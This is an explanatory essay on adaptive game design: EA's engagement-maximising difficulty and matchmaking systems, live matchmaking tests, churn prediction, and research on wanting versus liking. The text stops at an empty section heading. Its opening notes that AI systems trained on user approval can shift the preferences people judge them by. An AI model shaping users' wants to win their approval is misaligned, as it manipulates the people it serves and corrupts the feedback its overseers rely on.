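# Whether adaptive games change what players want, and what follows for AI built to satisfy user preferences

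## What it would mean for a game to change what a player wants

Adaptive game design automatically changes a video game for each player, using data about how that player plays. The software may make a puzzle easier after repeated failures, pick a weaker opponent, or give free coins to a player who seems likely to quit. Publishers use these techniques to keep people playing and paying. When someone plays more as a result, the question is whether the system served an existing want or created a new one. The same question arises for AI systems that companies train on their users' approval, since those systems can also affect the preferences people use to judge them.

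### The business and its measurement loop

Most mobile games are free-to-play, so the publisher earns its money from advertising and optional purchases. About 96% of mobile game downloads cost nothing upfront, according to the games outlet Outlook Respawn, yet players spent $81.8 billion inside mobile games in 2025, according to GamesBeat's *Apps beat games in mobile spend for the first time*. A publisher earns little from someone who installs a free game and forgets it, and only 27% of users across all gaming apps in 2025 came back the day after installing, according to data from the measurement company Adjust in PocketGamer.biz's *Mobile accounts for 55% of total games revenue in 2025* (2026). Sensor Tower's industry report *State of Gaming 2026* (2026) concludes that, with downloads falling and revenue flat, keeping existing players and earning more from them matters more than before.

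In the games industry, retention is the share of players who come back after a given number of days. Churn is when a player quits. Companies usually measure it as no play for a set number of days, so a player on a long holiday can be counted as having quit. Engagement is the amount of play, measured in rounds, days or time, and most of these systems maximise it.

Adaptation works in a loop that starts with the game recording what each player does, including rounds started and lost, time spent, and purchases made. From these records the company builds a player model, a statistical description that predicts what the player will do next, for instance how likely they are to quit after one more defeat. *Serious Games and AI* (2023) defines player models more broadly, to include models of a player's hidden mental states, and gives two commercial examples. In the zombie shooter Left 4 Dead, software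 tracks how players behave and adapts the coming waves of enemies to maintain rhythm and tension. The makers of the farming game FarmVille monitored play and used the predictions outside the game, to adapt Amazon marketing campaigns.

After making a prediction, the company adjusts the game. Adjusting the difficulty for a particular player is usually called dynamic difficulty adjustment. The company then measures the result, often with an A/B test, in which it gives the changed version to a random group of players, leaves the others with the old one, and compares the two groups. It keeps changes that raise the chosen measure and repeats the process.

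Predicting what a player will do and adjusting the game in response are separate achievements. A model may correctly forecast that a player is about to leave without showing what would keep her playing, or whether she would be glad to have stayed. In *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey of the field, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) separate the two for this reason. They judge that the evidence for both validated player models and sustained adaptation during play is less established than the evidence for AI that plays games. The adjustment loop, however, needs only a metric to increase, not a theory of the player.

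### Four explanations of a rise in play

Suppose a woman plays 10 rounds of a puzzle game a day. The publisher makes the puzzles easier and she plays 12. At least four things could explain the increase.

The game may now suit her existing tastes better, because she always wanted puzzles she could finish on the bus. Or her options or prices may have changed. An easier round takes less time and fewer paid extra lives, so 12 rounds now take the time and money that 10 did before. The new version may instead exploit a fixed weakness. She has always found it hard to stop after a win, and the easier game gives her more wins, so she plays longer than she would have chosen that morning. In all three cases, her preferences are unchanged. The remaining explanation is that her preferences changed, and weeks of easy wins have made her keener on the game than before.

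The publisher's log shows 12 rounds in every case. Restoring the old difficulty narrows down the explanations a little. If she returns to 10 rounds, a lasting change in her preferences looks unlikely, but the log still cannot show whether she played more because she enjoyed the easier game more, because it took less effort, or because it caught her at a weak moment. If she settles at 11, the cause might be a stronger desire to play, but it might also be the skill she gained in the easy weeks, which makes the hard puzzles go faster, or a friend who joined in the meantime. An average over many players is even harder to interpret, because a mean of 11 could come from everyone playing one extra round or from one player in ten doubling to 20 while the rest went back to 10.

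Some economists would resist saying that the player's preferences had changed, even at 11. In a 1977 paper, George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that stable preferences can explain addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of advertising, provided one looks for changes in prices and incomes. On this view, the player's past rounds are like a skill or an asset (economists call it a habit stock) that makes the next round worth more to her without changing her underlying tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, which discusses the paper, lists reasons to think that preferences do change, including that people remember their own preferences changing and that the idea of cultivating a taste makes little sense otherwise.

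For judging games, much of this dispute is about which part of the equation should represent the change. A workable definition is that a person's preferences have changed if, given the same options and information, they would make a lastingly different choice. This definition counts an acquired habit as a change, whatever one calls the mechanism. It also keeps the useful part of Stigler and Becker's scepticism, that one should first rule out prices and information as explanations.

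### What choices reveal

Inferring what people want from how they behave is an established practice. A revealed preference is a preference inferred from what a person chooses rather than from what she says. In the simplest version, option X is at least as good as option Y for someone if she ever chooses X from a set that also contains Y. Economists add a consistency condition called the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that if she chooses X from one set containing both options, she never chooses Y and leaves X from another.

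This is hard to apply to choices made at different times. Suppose a player chooses another round over stopping on Monday, but on Tuesday she chooses to stop. She has either broken the axiom, changed her preferences, or faced options on Tuesday that only looked the same, and her choices alone don't settle which. The Stanford entry gives an example of how options can look the same but differ. A polite guest, Erna, declines the last apple in the bowl, but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Similarly, one more round with teammates waiting is a different option from one more round alone.

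A player's choices can also change because her beliefs do. She may keep playing because she thinks a rare item is due, then stop once she learns the odds, even though she wants the item just as much. The philosopher Hausman (2012) is among the critics who reject equating preferences with the ranking implicit in choices. On his account, preferences are states of mind, and choices are actions that depend on beliefs as well as preferences.

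People also choose things that they do not, on reflection, want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host who sees a guest empty the bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping that somebody would take the bowl away. Their formal model gives each user an impulsive part and a reflective part, and treats the reflective part's preferences as the person's real ones. Each item (a video, say, or by extension a round of a game) is worth *v* on average to the reflective part until it has had enough, which happens after any given item with probability 1 − *q*. Each item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. And after each item the impulsive part takes over with probability *p* and goes straight on to the next. On average, then, the person gets 1/(1 − *q*)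 items that she values, followed by *p*/(1 − *p*) items that she does not:

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = *v*/(1 − *q*) − *W* × session length

Suppose *v* = 2, *W* = 1, *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.5. The average session is then 11 items long, with a net benefit of 9. If the platform finds content with a stronger impulsive pull, raising *p* to 0.9, sessions lengthen to 19 items but the benefit drops to 1. An A/B test measuring engagement would show a large gain. If *p* rose to 0.95, a session would run to 29 items at a net loss of 9, so the reflective part, which decides whether to open the app, would not open it, and engagement would fall to zero. If the platform had instead kept *p* at 0.5 and found content that stays interesting for longer, raising *q* to 0.95, sessions would have lengthened to 21 items and the benefit would have risen to 19.

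Two changes that look much alike in the log can therefore have opposite effects on a person's welfare, while her two sets of preferences stay fixed. Kleinberg and his co-authors assume a platform that is trying to make its users happy, so the problem does not depend on greed. Their model leaves out the possibility that the content changes the person, which would need a different kind of model.

### Wanting and liking

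Even a person with no inner conflict could pursue a thing more without enjoying it more. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, who separate "wanting", the pull towards a reward, from "liking", the pleasure taken in it. Researchers can gauge liking in animals from facial reactions, because sweet tastes make human infants, apes and rats lick their lips, and bitter ones make them gape. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), Robinson and Berridge describe what happened when researchers used a toxin to destroy rats' dopamine projections. Many scientists then took dopamine, a chemical messenger, to be the source of pleasure. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant regions never voluntarily ate, drank or sought any other reward. But when the experimenters ran a sweet solution into their mouths, they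 still licked their lips as other rats do.

Raising dopamine instead of lowering it gives a matching result. In *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards*, Peciña and colleagues (2003) studied mice with a mutation that raised the dopamine between their brain cells by 70%. On a runway with a sweet reward at the end, the mutants left the start box sooner than ordinary mice, paused less on the way and needed fewer trials to learn the task, but their facial reactions to sugar were no stronger.

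"Wanting" in this sense also differs from a considered desire. It tends to come in short surges when a cue for the reward appears, and it can contradict everything the animal has learned. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes rats that had learned to shrink from a lever because its appearance meant a mouthful of disgustingly salty water. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats salt-deficient for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled it, even though they had not tasted the salt again and so could not have learned that they now liked it.

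There is some evidence that this carries over to people. Robinson and Berridge cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and steady. They also report that up to 45% of Parkinson's patients on drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may experience strong new urges, sometimes to gamble or shop compulsively. This is a very clear case of an outside intervention creating a want, but the intervention is a drug. Robinson and Berridge are more tentative about behaviour without drugs, which is the closer comparison for games. They now believe that some vulnerable people become sensitised through gambling or similar activities, based on brain imaging of people who already have the problem.

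Some researchers doubt that wanting and liking are separate. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls (2025) argues that a single specification of a goal explains both why an animal works for a reward and what it feels on getting it, which is an efficient way for evolution to build a brain. The clearest separations do come from toxins, mutations and medicines, and in ordinary life people mostly want what they like. The experiments show that the two can separate, so the number of rounds played cannot substitute for a measure of pleasure, but they do not show that any game has caused such a separation.

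### Five tests

A claim that a game changed what somebody wants needs evidence of several different kinds. Five checks cover most of the ground.

| Test | Question | In the puzzle game |
|---|---|---|
| Same options | Does the person choose differently from an unchanged menu? | Offer the old puzzles at the old prices, before and after the easy weeks |
| Removal | Does the difference last once the feature is gone? | Keep counting rounds for weeks after the old difficulty returns |
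| Transfer | Does it spread to other activities? | See whether she now looks for quick wins in other games or hobbies |
| Enjoyment | Does liking rise with wanting? | Ask her to rate rounds that she has just played |
| Endorsement | Does the person approve of the change, before and after? | Ask in advance whether she would accept becoming a keener player, and ask again later |

Same options, removal and transfer bear on whether a want changed, while enjoyment and endorsement bear on whether the change was bad. People often acquire new wants, for example by learning an instrument or making friends with a birdwatcher, and they don't usually consider this harmful.

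In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran what amounts to a removal test, though on social media, web browsers and YouTube rather than games. They recruited about 2,000 American adults and offered a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others did, and in the following three weeks, 12 minutes less. The effect outlasted the payments but faded, as with the player at 11 rounds who is drifting back towards 10.

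The same experiment also found evidence of poor self-control. A tool that let people set binding time limits on their own phones cut use by 22 minutes a day, and 78% of those who had it set such limits with no reward for doing so. That is hard to explain unless they expected to use the apps more than they wished. Habit and poor self-control were both present in the same sample, so a rise in play may have more than one cause. The participants were volunteers recruited through advertisements early in the coronavirus pandemic, so the exact sizes of these effects may not hold elsewhere.

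Transfer is the hardest of the tests to pass, but passing it is the strongest evidence that a game has changed what a player wants, because skill at one game or a collection of unlocked items cannot explain a change in what the player does elsewhere. Failing it proves little, because a player can come to want one particular thing without wanting others like it.

A person has to endorse a change in what they want both before and after it happens. Approval given only afterwards may be a product of the change itself, while people asked only beforehand will turn down tastes they cannot yet appreciate, such as a taste for chess. The test is for a second-order preference, a preference about one's own preferences, such as a smoker's preference not to want cigarettes. It also helps to tell people where a want came from. The Stanford entry describes a case from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, in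 which a car salesman trains himself to love the useless accessories he sells. After he is laid off, he is offered a car with all of them fitted, but he remembers how he acquired the taste and does not act on it.

### Fixed and adaptive designs

A game can shape what a player wants through a fixed design, which treats every player by the same rules, or through a system that adapts to each player. Evidence about the two is often mixed up. Robinson and Berridge report that a cue which predicts food half the time attracts rats more strongly than one which predicts it every time. This is a finding about a fixed design, because the odds were one in two whatever the rat did. It does not show that tuning the odds to each rat would have had a greater effect.

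Some cases fall in between. A publisher that tests twenty versions of a daily bonus and ships the one that raises play most is using player data to choose the design, but every player then gets the same bonus, so the design doesn't adapt to the individual. To show that adaptation itself has an effect, a study would have to compare players under the adaptive system with players who get the same mix of easy and hard rounds in an order that ignores how they are doing. A comparison with the old, harder game cannot separate the effect of personalisation from the effect of easier puzzles.

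The difference matters because an adaptive system can find a weakness that only a few people have and exploit it only in them. Kleinberg and his colleagues extend their party metaphor to a host who can engineer each crisp to maximise how many the guest eats. Such a system would use whichever of the four routes made a given person play more, and nobody at the company would need to know which. Adaptation also makes endorsement harder to obtain. A publisher can describe a fixed rule to players in advance and let them decide, but what an adaptive system will do to a particular player depends on what it later learns about her.

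## Electronic Arts' systems for choosing difficulty and opponents

In 2017, engineers at the American publisher Electronic Arts (EA) described two adaptive systems designed to keep people playing for as long as possible. One sets a game's difficulty for each player, and the other chooses each player's opponents. Dynamic difficulty adjustment, the technique used in the first, originally had a different purpose.

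### Matching challenge to skill

Robin Hunicke, a computer scientist and game designer, argued for dynamic difficulty adjustment in a 2005 paper. Hamlet, a system that Hunicke built with Vernell Chapman inside the shooting game Half-Life, shows the technique's original aim most clearly. Their paper *AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games* starts from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's idea of flow, a state of full absorption in an activity. Players get frustrated when a game is too hard and bored when it is too easy, so the challenge has to rise with their skill.

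Hamlet's task was to spot players who were "flailing", meaning that they kept running out of health or ammunition before they could finish a fight. It recorded how much damage a player took from moment to moment and treated the total over the next stretch of play as normally distributed. It could then calculate the chance that this total would exceed the health she had left, *z*:

chance of running out = 1 − *F*(*z*)

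Here *F*(*z*) is the probability of taking damage of *z* or less. Suppose a fight takes 40 points of health on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A player who enters it with 50 points has about a 16% chance of running out of health, and one who enters with 30 has about an 84% chance. When the risk was high, the system could leave a health pack nearby or make the enemies less accurate. If the player kept struggling, it could replace upcoming enemies with a type she had beaten before.

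The designer set the system's target. One policy kept players at around 50% health, and a harsher one for experienced players kept them at 15 or 20%. Hunicke and Chapman wanted to hold players in engaging loops of play "for the most appropriate period of time". They planned to test Hamlet with heart-rate monitors, and would judge it by whether players survived longer while staying equally aroused, rather than by how many hours they played.

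### Difficulty that maximises the number of rounds

*Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (2017), by Xue, Wu and colleagues at EA, argues that systems of this kind have no quantitative objective, so they cannot work out how strongly to react to signs of boredom or frustration. The paper proposes maximising a single number instead, the player's engagement over the whole game.

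They represent a player's progress as a graph. Each point is a state defined by the level she has reached and the number of her current attempt at it. If she wins, she moves to the first attempt at the next level, and if she loses, to the next attempt at the same level. After either result, she may instead quit for good.

The mathematics appears in an EA patent that lists all five of the paper's authors among its inventors, Aghdaie, Kolen and colleagues (2022), in *Realtime dynamic modification and optimization of gameplay parameters within a video game*. For attempt *t* at level *k*, let *w* be the chance of winning, *c*<sub>W</sub> the chance of quitting after a win, and *c*<sub>L</sub> the chance of quitting after a loss. The number of rounds the player can be expected to play from that point, *R*(*k*, *t*), is then:

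*R*(*k*, *t*) = 1 + *w*(1 − *c*<sub>W</sub>) *R*(*k* + 1, 1) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *c*<sub>L</sub>) *R*(*k*, *t* + 1)

The 1 is the round she is about to play. The next term is the chance that she wins and stays, multiplied by the number of rounds she can expect to play from the start of the next level. The last term is the same product for losing and trying again. The quitting probabilities come from records of similar players. The system chooses the win rates that maximize *R*, within lower and upper limits that the game's designers set for each state.

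In any one state, *R* is linear in *w*, so the best win rate is always at one of the two limits. It is the upper limit if a win leads to more expected rounds than a loss, and the lower limit if it leads to fewer.

A small example shows the method at work. All its numbers are invented. A game has two levels, and finishing the second one ends it. After a first failure at a level, 20% of players quit, and after a second failure everybody does. After winning level 1, 5% quit. The designers allow win rates between 30% and 80%. The calculation runs backwards from the end:

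- Second attempt at level 2: this is the last round whatever happens, so *R* = 1.
- First attempt at level 2: a win ends the game, while a loss leaves an 80% chance of one more round. The best win rate is 30%, which gives *R* = 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 1 = 1.56.
- Second attempt at level 1: a loss now means quitting, so the best win rate is 80%, and *R* = 1 + 0.8 × 0.95 × 1.56 = 2.19.
- First attempt at level 1: a win is worth 0.95 × 1.56 = 1.48 further rounds and a loss is worth 0.8 × 2.19 = 1.75. The best win rate is 30%, and *R* = 2.67.

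With a win rate of 50% throughout, the player could expect to play 2.33 rounds, so the optimised version yields 14% more play. It does this by making her likely to fail at first and then helping her when she is about to leave. This pattern follows from the quitting probabilities rather than from a designer's choice. If 40% of players quit after a first failure instead of 20%, the best win rate for the first attempt at level 1 rises from 30% to 80%. The final level is hard partly because the game ends after two levels. A publisher that keeps adding levels loses nothing when a player finishes one.

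The system can change the win rate without rewriting the game by choosing the seed, the number from which the software generates a level. Automated players can test which seeds produce easier levels. The patent describes adjustments on two timescales. If a player seems likely to quit soon, the game gets easier so that she can progress. If she is clearing levels quickly but her sessions are getting shorter, the difficulty rises more steeply over the following levels.

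Xue and colleagues report that they applied this approach in several EA games and saw engagement improve by up to 9%, with a neutral effect on revenue. It is unclear how much of the gain came from personalisation, because lower difficulty can raise play by itself, as a trial described by Columbia Business School found. The flat revenue shows that people could play more without spending more, but not whether they were glad to play more.

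One aim of the patent is to make adjustments that players find hard to notice. An earlier EA patent, *Dynamic difficulty adjustment* (Aghdaie, Kolen and colleagues, 2018), covers versions that are "undetectable by a user". Hiding an adjustment can benefit the player, since a puzzle loses its point if she knows the game has made it easier for her. But it also prevents her from approving or refusing the adjustment, and the endorsement test is about that choice.

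Players of EA's football games have often alleged that hidden adjustments decide their matches. According to GameSpot's *EA Patent On Adaptive Difficulty System Outlines Ways To Keep You Playing*, EA says on its website that it does not use its patented difficulty technology in the Madden, FIFA or NHL series or in any of its online games. The patent itself is not evidence that EA uses the technology in any game.

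### Opponents chosen to prevent quitting

When people play against each other, the main thing a publisher can vary is the opponent. Most matchmaking systems pair players of similar skill, on the theory that close contests are the most enjoyable. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), in *EOMM*, set out to replace that rule. EOMM stands for engagement optimised matchmaking, and the authors came from EA and two universities. They began with data from a popular EA game, which showed that the share of players who stopped for at least a week varied with the results of their last three matches:

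| Last three results | Share who then stopped for a week |
|---|---|
| Draw, loss, win; or loss, loss, win; or loss, draw, win; or three draws | 2.6–2.7% |
| Three wins | 3.7% |
| Draw, loss, loss; or loss, win, loss; or loss, draw, loss | 4.6–4.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Three losses | 5.1% |

If the table lists the latest match last, it suggests that players are least likely to quit just after a win ends a losing streak. Players who won after two losses quit about half as often as those who lost three in a row, and less often than those who won three in a row. These are averages for players who happened to have each record, not the results of an experiment. Weak players lose three in a row more often than strong ones, and they may quit for reasons that an easier opponent would not remove.

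The system represents each player waiting for a match as a point in a graph and draws a line between every two players. A skill rating predicts how likely each of them is to win, lose or draw against the other. A second model uses each player's recent record to predict her chance of quitting after each of those results. The line's weight is the sum of the two players' predicted chances of quitting.

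The table can illustrate the effect. Suppose Ann has lost her last two matches and Ben has won his last two. Ignoring draws, if Ann beats Ben, their chances of quitting add up to about 7.6% (2.7% for her and 4.9% for him). If Ben wins, they add up to 8.8%. The expected total is about 8.2% if they are evenly matched, lower if Ann is stronger, and higher if she is weaker. Across a whole pool of players, the total tends to be lowest when those on a losing run face opponents they can beat.

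The last step is to divide the pool into pairs with the lowest possible total weight. Mathematicians call this a minimum weight perfect matching. Standard algorithms find it without checking every possible split. Repeatedly taking the remaining pair with the lowest weight can miss it. With four players, the pair with the lowest risk might have a weight of 5% but leave a pair with a weight of 30%, when a different split would have given two pairs at 12% each and a total of 24% instead of 35%.

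Chen and his colleagues also prove that pairing players of equal skill is only a special case of their method. If a player's chance of quitting depends only on the result of her next match, the two players' combined risk of quitting is twice the risk after a draw if they draw, and otherwise the risk after a win plus the risk after a loss. When the combined risk is lower for a draw, the best policy is to pair equals, because that produces the most draws. When it is higher for a draw, pairing equals is the worst policy. If quitting depends only on what happened before the match, the choice of opponent makes no difference, so random pairing does just as well. If quitting depends on both the player's record and the next result, as the table suggests, no rule based on skill alone can be best in general.

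The argument assumes that equally skilled players draw more often, but in the EA data about 20% of matches ended in a draw whatever the gap in skill. If that share is fixed, and quitting depends only on the next result, every way of pairing players, including pairing equals, has the same total risk of quitting. The general conclusion still holds, but this game was not an example of the special case.

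The evidence that the method works comes from a simulation. Chen and his colleagues used data from 36.9 million one-against-one matches, played by 1.68 million people in the first half of 2016, to estimate the spread of skill and train a model to predict whether a player would start another match within eight hours. They then filled a virtual waiting pool with players drawn from the data, paired them by different methods, and used the models to simulate who won and who left. They repeated this 10,000 times for each pool size.

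In a pool of 400 players, the new method kept an average of 209.4 per round, against 207.4 for skill-based pairing. Its advantage averaged about 0.7% in pools of 200 to 500, but skill-based pairing did better in a pool of 100. The paper's estimate of a 15% gain for people who play 20 rounds comes from compounding the 0.7% advantage 20 times. But the simulation did not follow anyone through 20 rounds, because each round began with a new sample of players.

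A deeper weakness is that the same model of quitting both chose the pairs and determined who quit. The simulation shows that the algorithm is good at minimising predicted quitting, but not that real players would behave as the model predicts. EA also patented a matchmaking system that arranges users in connected graphs. Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent no. 10,286,327* gives the patent's priority date as October 2016 and its issue date as May 2019. Neither the patent nor the simulation shows that EA has used engagement-optimised matchmaking in a released game.

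### Losing streaks and hidden states

The EA method handles each match separately, although pairing two players now also affects whom each can usefully face next. In *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022) worked out what a publisher should do if it planned further ahead. Their simplest model has strong and weak players, who quit only after a losing streak.

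Suppose every player quits after two losses in a row. A weak player who has just won will stay after one loss, but a strong player who has just lost will not. If the publisher pairs them, the strong player will probably win and both will stay. If it instead pairs two equally skilled players who have each just lost, one of them will quit unless they draw. The optimal policy therefore matches as many safe weak players as possible with strong players who are one loss from quitting. When there are too many weak players, the policy also pairs some who are close to quitting with strong opponents. Those players will probably lose and leave, but sacrificing them can raise the total that the publisher is maximising.

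The later journal version, *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, estimates that its approach would raise engagement by 4–6% over skill-based matching. Its case study used 5.4 million matches from the online chess site Lichess, according to INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026). The gain was calculated from match records, not measured by running the policy on live players. Lei, a co-author, told INFORMS that "fairness and engagement are not always the same thing". The model also suggests that letting people pay for an advantage can raise overall engagement when most players are weak, because it changes who is likely to beat whom.

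In both models, people's reactions to winning and losing are fixed. Huang, Jasin and Manchanda (2019), in *Level Up*, allow these reactions to change. They analysed 29 months of records from 1,309 randomly chosen players using a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which a person moves between states that can only be inferred from behaviour. The states were low, medium and high engagement. Events in the game affected which state a player moved to, and her state affected how much she played.

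A higher total score raised the engagement of players in the low and high states but not of those in the medium state. Players in the low and medium states, but not the high state, responded well to scores that varied from round to round. The researchers interpret this response as a liking for challenge. The matching algorithm estimates each player's current state as she plays and assigns her to the round that should make her play most. Huang and her colleagues estimate that this increases play by 4–8%.

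*What video gamers can teach us about customer engagement* (Guest, 2017) reports that the new algorithm was compared with random matching, and that a company would still need time and effort to switch to it. The figure therefore looks like an estimate from the model rather than a result from live games. Random matching is also a weaker baseline than the skill-based matching that many competitive games use.

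### Tests on live players

*EnMatch*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, extended engagement optimised matchmaking to team games in 2024. Unlike the EA simulation, this system, from the Chinese publisher NetEase, was tested live. Quitting varied with a player's role on the team as well as with the result. After three straight losses, 8.4% of those who had played the main role each time quit, compared with 6.2% of those who had played in support. After three straight wins, 4.9% of main-role players quit, compared with 5.9% of support players.

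For two weeks, NetEase tested the system against several others in an online basketball game and an online role-playing game, giving each method the same share of traffic and counting the total matches played. The new system produced 1.6% more matches in the basketball game and 7.2% more in the role-playing game than the next best methods, which were also designed to maximise engagement. Compared with the best method labelled as seeking fair matches, the gains were about 13% and 16%. Aiming at engagement instead of fairness made people play more, at least for two weeks, though the system still limited how far apart in skill the players in a match could be.

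Activision, which publishes the shooting series Call of Duty, judged fairness more favourably. According to its *Matchmaking Series* (2024), Call of Duty at the time gave most weight to connection quality, then to waiting time, with skill among several other factors. In early 2024 the company tested looser limits on differences in skill within a match in Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III, applying them to half of the players in North America and changing nothing for the other half.

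After a month, Activision divided the players into ten equal groups by skill. In the nine lower groups, players with looser matching were less likely to return within 14 days than those in the half whose matching was unchanged. Only the top tenth returned more often. With looser matching, the rate of quitting during matches rose for 80% of players and fell noticeably only for the top tenth, and one-sided matches became more common for everyone. When Activision instead tightened matching, quitting during matches fell for 90% of players, but strong players had a worse time, and the company decided against the change.

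This seems to conflict with the EA simulation, in which pairing by skill kept hardly any more players than pairing at random. The difference may arise because the EA model considers only whether the player will win, lose or draw the upcoming match, so a narrow defeat and a rout count the same. In Call of Duty, looser matching increased routs, among other things, and Activision had found in surveys that players report less fun when there are more routs. The time spans also differ, at eight hours for the simulation and two weeks for Activision's count of returning players.

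Activision argues that looser matching would eventually hurt even the strongest players. As weaker players left, those above them would become the lowest-ranked, start losing, and leave in turn. The company expects this, but the test did not run long enough to show it. Because skill limits are a fixed rule, the test also does not show the effect of tailoring matches to each person's chance of quitting.

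Many players dislike skill-based matchmaking and complain about it online. Denzer, in *Activision report claims players don't hate SBMM as much as they say*, contrasts those complaints with Activision's test, in which most people played less when the company relaxed the system. Stated and revealed preferences seem to conflict here, but the conflict may be smaller than it looks. The people who complain may be a minority, perhaps including some of the strong players who did better under looser matching. A player can also dislike the effort of constant close matches and still quit sooner after a string of heavy defeats. And Activision ran the experiment without telling players, according to VGC's *Removing skill-based matchmaking leads to a drop in players, Activision study suggests* (2024), so they never chose between the two systems.

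Players can't easily tell from playing a game whether it is rigging their matches. Activision points out that in any five perfectly even games, about 3% of players will lose all five by chance. In a game with a million players, that is about 30,000 people. To tell such a streak from a deliberate one, a player would need the company's records or a controlled comparison between accounts.

### Shaping wants without representing them

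EA's difficulty system maximises the expected number of rounds, and its matchmaking method minimises predicted quitting. Neither formula has a term for enjoyment. The 2022 patent instead relies on the assumption that the longer someone plays a game, the more likely it is that she enjoys it. This is a reasonable way to guess who likes a game, but it is less safe as a target, as Kleinberg and his co-authors' model of the impulsive user illustrates.

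Designers could have aimed for enjoyment instead. Chen and his colleagues at EA cite an earlier matchmaking proposal for the shooter Ghost Recon Online, which trained a neural network to predict enjoyment using feedback from players after each match. They object that nobody had shown this method could collect enough answers, whereas data on quitting are collected automatically. Activision accepts that fun can't be measured directly and combines surveys with data on quitting and returning. A more recent system, described in Mi and Gao's *Engagement-Oriented Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* (2025), adjusts difficulty when a player's time in the game starts to drop. In their test with 100 volunteers, both playing time and scores on a questionnaire about absorption in the game went up. However, the volunteers answered the questionnaire after two weeks of play, and the system responded only to playing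 time.

The EA formulas also have no term for changes in what a player wants, but a system using them could still cause such changes. Suppose months of early failures followed by timely wins make some players keener on a game and so less likely to quit after a loss. The publisher then records less quitting among players with that history. When it updates its predictions, the system assigns the same pattern to more players, which selects for a stronger desire to play.

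How far a system could go in this direction depends on how much of a player's past its model includes and how far ahead it plans. EA's progression graph plans to the end of the game but describes a player only by her level and attempt, so it cannot plan a change in her tastes. It could pick up the effects of such a change only through updated quitting rates. The matchmaking method uses a player's last ten matches but plans only for the next one. Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei plan over a long horizon, but their model assumes that a player's tolerance for losing never changes.

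The model by Huang and her colleagues comes closest to representing a change in what players want, because events in the game can move a player into a more engaged state. Their algorithm estimates the player's current state and acts on it. A version that planned further ahead could score higher by moving people into whichever state makes them play most. Even then, the state would summarize how much someone plays, not why.

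The live results don't settle whether these systems changed what players want, because EA, NetEase and Activision all report what players did while the systems were running. A company that split its players as Activision did could run a removal test by giving both halves the same matchmaking again and comparing how much they played over the next several months. It would have to count everyone originally assigned to each half, including those who had left, because the players who remained would be the ones who liked the game most to begin with. Even a lasting difference could reflect skill or friends rather than changed wants.

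## Predicting who will quit, and a trial of easier puzzles on 330,000 players

EA's systems choose a player's win rate or opponent based on estimates of how likely that player is to quit. Many publishers make such estimates so they can send a gift, a message or an easier level to players who seem about to leave. *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) analyses a randomised trial that provides the clearest evidence of how an easier game affects these players.

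### How a company predicts quitting

To train a model that predicts who will quit, an analyst first has to decide which past players quit. Players of a subscription game cancel their contract, but players of a free game just stop opening it, and the publisher usually can't see whether they have deleted it. Analysts therefore have to go by inactivity, as *A Rolling-Window Framework for Churn Prediction and Behavioral Driver Identification* (2026) explains for pay-per-use services in general.

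How long a player must be inactive to count as having quit depends on how often they usually play. Periáñez, Saas and colleagues (2017), in *Churn Prediction in Mobile Social Games*, set the threshold at ten days for the Japanese role-playing game Age of Ishtaria. They studied only the biggest spenders, known as whales, who play nearly every day. Some whales came back after a ten-day gap, but their later purchases made up only 1.4% of the group's revenue. The same gap would be much weaker evidence of quitting for somebody who plays on occasional weekends.

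The analyst then chooses features, the measurements the model uses to predict churn. *Predicting player churn in the wild* (Hadiji, Sifa and colleagues, 2014) was the first churn study to cover several free-to-play games. It used features that any game can record, such as playing time, session length and the gaps between sessions, and these predicted churn accurately in five games. Periáñez and colleagues chose similar features, including days since the last purchase and the difference between a player's recent activity and lifetime average. According to the analytics company GameAnalytics, recent activity, such as the number of logins on each of the past 14 days, was among the strongest predictors in two games from the German publisher Wooga. These models mostly detect people who have already started to play less, and the features do not record why.

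In the simplest kind of model, the software learns to sort players into those who will quit and those who will stay. Periáñez and her colleagues wanted to know when each player would quit, which raises a difficulty. Many players are still active when the data end, so nobody knows their quitting date. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive at the end of a study, and they handle it with survival analysis. If *n* players are still in the data just before some day and *d* of them quit on it, the estimated share still playing, *S*, becomes:

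new *S* = old *S* × (1 − *d*/*n*)

Suppose a game has 100 players and 10 quit on day 10, so *S* falls to 90%. Another 30 of the 100 joined recently, so their records end on day 15, while they are still playing. On day 20, 6 of the remaining 60 quit, and *S* falls to 90% × 90% = 81%. The formula counts the 30 recent players until their records end. Treating them as permanent survivors would have given 84%, and excluding them entirely would have given 77%.

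To make predictions for individuals, the software repeatedly splits the players into groups whose survival curves differ as much as possible, for instance by the level they have reached and then by the days since their last purchase. These splits form a tree, and Periáñez and her colleagues combined 1,000 such trees, trained on 2,500 whales. This produced a separate curve for each player, and they used the day a player's curve falls to 50% as the threshold for treating that player as at risk.

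### How accurate the predictions are

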